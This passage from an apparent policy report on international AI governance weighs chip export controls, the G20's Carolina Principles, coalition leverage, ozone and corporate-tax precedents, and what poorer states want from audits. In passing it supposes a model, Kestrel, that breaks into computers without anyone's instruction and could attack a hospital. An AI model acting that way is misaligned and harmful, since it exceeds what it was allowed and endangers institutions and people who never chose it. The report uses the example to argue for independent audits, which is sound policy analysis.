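The chip restrictions make an audit agreement harder to negotiate because they take away an obvious incentive. Belfield proposes giving countries access to advanced chips if they comply with safety standards. But the United States withholds its best chips from China because it is competing with China militarily and economically. If China expected this to continue however well it audited its developers, the prospect of chips would give it no reason to accept audits. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said in September that he saw no reason to relax the controls.

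Bessent insists that safety can be kept separate from this competition. That is believable for an incident channel, which helps both countries and reveals little, but less so for data centre inspections, which would reveal how many chips China has and how well the American controls are working. The two governments may well exchange some testing methods in 2027. They seem unlikely to agree to let each other's inspectors, or anyone else's, examine their frontier models until they settle at least part of the dispute over chips.

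### The G20 and Britain's year in the chair

The United States chaired the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that American officials would ask the other members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

The next day every member, including China, endorsed a non-binding document, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). In it, the ministers ask members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" while still taking part in international discussions. They want governments to use existing rules for each sector where possible and to write new ones only for problems that existing laws cannot handle. The Star reported that the document tells countries to avoid new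 regulatory bodies for AI, but the text contains no such clause.

A government could still require audits under these principles. Existing laws do not deal well with an AI agent that breaks into a computer without anyone's instruction, so a new rule would fill a gap. The principles also support international standards. In a longer statement issued the same day, the G20 (2026) ministers encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI", but they also affirm that consumers will decide through free competition which models suit them best. Kestrel could attack a hospital that never bought it, and consumer choice would not protect that hospital.

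The G20's leaders are to consider the principles at their summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States had cut much of the G20's agenda before the summit. The conversation between the two presidents may therefore matter more for AI than anything all twenty members sign.

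Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. As chair, it will organise the meetings and propose the agenda, but members decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block any text on mandatory audits. Britain would do better to begin with subjects both have already endorsed. For example, it could ask members to agree on a way to measure how often a model enters computers without permission. Britain's institute has more experience than most of running such tests and of how they go wrong.

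Another route is bank regulation. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, told finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan. The United States and China both belong to the board. Regulators could agree that a large bank should not connect an AI agent to its payment systems unless an independent auditor has tested it. The Carolina Principles favour sector-specific rules like this one. The rule would cover only models that banks use, but a developer that wanted banks as customers would have to submit its models for testing.

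The G7 looks less promising in the short term. France held its presidency in 2026, and the United States holds it in 2027. Companies can keep answering the OECD's questionnaire about the Hiroshima code, but an American chair is unlikely to make the code compulsory.

### The leverage of the willing states

A coalition might include the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and Norway. Together they produce a little over a quarter of the world's economic output, about as much as the United States. Leading AI developers publish little about which countries their revenue comes from, but figures from older technology companies give some idea. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29 per cent of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024, mostly from advertising.

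Suppose Kestrel's developer earns $40 billion a year, and would lose a quarter of that, $10 billion, by leaving the coalition's market. Five audits at $1 million each would cost 0.05 per cent of the lost revenue, so the company would almost certainly accept them. The coalition has plenty of leverage over companies as long as its demands are this cheap. If it demanded the model's weights or a six-month pause, a company might keep its newest model out of the coalition's market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe because it considered the rules unpredictable.

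The EU can already enforce the AI Act against foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. A developer usually sells much the same model everywhere, so an audit for European regulators would also be useful to Australians or Kenyans. But the Act would not apply to Kestrel 2 if the developer used it only in its own American offices. The Act is also hard to enforce against open-weight models. Italy ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data through its chatbot in January 2025, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights.

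The coalition is vulnerable to retaliation by developers' governments. The Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to relax its digital rules, according to The Star. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The temporary ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models showed another possible form of retaliation. A coalition that threatened to exclude American models would have to consider what its hospitals and companies would do if the United States withdrew those models first.

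The Netherlands and Japan have a different kind of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies dominate the markets for several related products, including the light-sensitive chemicals used in the process. Without these supplies, no country could keep expanding its production of advanced chips for long.

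The two countries have already used much of this leverage against China. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, but the licence lapsed in 2019 after American pressure. ASML never shipped the machine, so the Dutch cannot threaten to stop such sales. They could further restrict older machines and repairs, but that would reduce ASML's sales, 36 per cent of which came from China in 2024. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of parts, and within two months the Dutch had suspended the order that gave them control.

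A ban on chip equipment sales to the United States would be extreme and probably unworkable. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the American government could stop production. Even a successful ban would not affect the chips that developers already own. Dutch and Japanese control over chip equipment would therefore be most useful in an agreement that included the United States, to make sure that new chips went only to countries that allowed inspections.

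### Ozone and corporate tax

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, at first spread without some major powers. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it initially, but China and India did not join. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and the cheapest ones used chemicals that the treaty restricted.

Members gave outsiders three reasons to join. They banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. They gave poorer members an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 they agreed on a fund to help those members switch to other chemicals, starting at $160 million over three years and rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has since ratified the treaty.

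This is encouraging for a coalition that wants to grow, but the United States was the largest producer of these chemicals and supported the treaty from the beginning. Its manufacturers could also sell the substitutes. Scientists could check compliance from a distance by measuring the chemicals in the air, whereas secretly training an AI model leaves no such trace. In 2018 they noticed unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China.

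The 15 per cent minimum corporate tax is a warning about what happens when a major power leaves an agreement. More than 130 countries agreed on the tax in 2021. A company that pays 5 per cent tax on a €100 million profit in a low-tax country pays €10 million less than it would at 15 per cent. That country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates may. A government therefore could not protect its companies from the tax by staying out of the agreement.

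The rule was well designed to deal with a country that refused to join, but American pressure weakened it. In January 2025 Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American corporate groups from the main international rules, on the grounds that the United States had its own minimum tax, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries accepted a similar arrangement in January 2026.

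Dozens of countries still apply the tax, so a former OECD official's judgement in IPS Journal that the agreement unravelled is a little too strong. But the exemption covers many of the world's largest companies, and an AI coalition could make the same concession. If the United States threatened tariffs, members might agree to treat the White House Accord as equivalent to their own audits. American developers could then sell Kestrel 2 throughout the coalition after an audit that checked their controls but did not test the model.

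The two cases suggest that a coalition can attract a country that wants money and trade more easily than it can resist a leading power that refuses to take part. Members could protect themselves by deciding in advance what counts as an equivalent audit. For example, they could accept an American auditor's report, but only if the auditor had tested the model herself and could publish her findings. Members could then compromise on who does the audit and still require one. They could also agree to share any losses from retaliation, so the United States could not force them to back down one at a time.

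### What poorer states want in return

Countries without frontier developers mainly want to be able to test the models they use and to share in the benefits of AI. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China and co-sponsored by the United States, that endorsed greater help with AI skills and infrastructure. It passed by consensus, but funding that help is harder than endorsing it.

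China presents WAICO as an answer to these demands. Xi called its foundation a response to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres told the same conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. Kenya is the only African member of the International Network. If the willing states offer poorer countries only rules to follow, WAICO will look more attractive to those countries.

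The willing states would benefit from helping. Models can behave less safely in some languages than in others, and American or European auditors who cannot read Swahili or Haitian Creole may miss faults that local testers would notice quickly. If a central audit fund took in $50 million a year, 5 per cent of it would pay for 25 small teams, at $100,000 each, to test models in languages that developers neglect. The teams would need legal access to the models and the authority to publish what they found.

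Sharing the benefits means sharing access to models and computing power. The American order in June is a serious problem for the coalition. A health ministry that builds its services on an American model now knows that a foreign government can switch it off without warning. If the ministry downloads a Chinese open-weight model instead, nobody can take it away, but the model may not have been audited and the ministry would have to run it on its own computers. A coalition that wants such countries to buy only audited models will have to guarantee that they can keep using them, perhaps by requiring developers to promise a year's notice before withdrawing one from a hospital or a public service. Developers could make that promise only if their own governments agreed to respect it.
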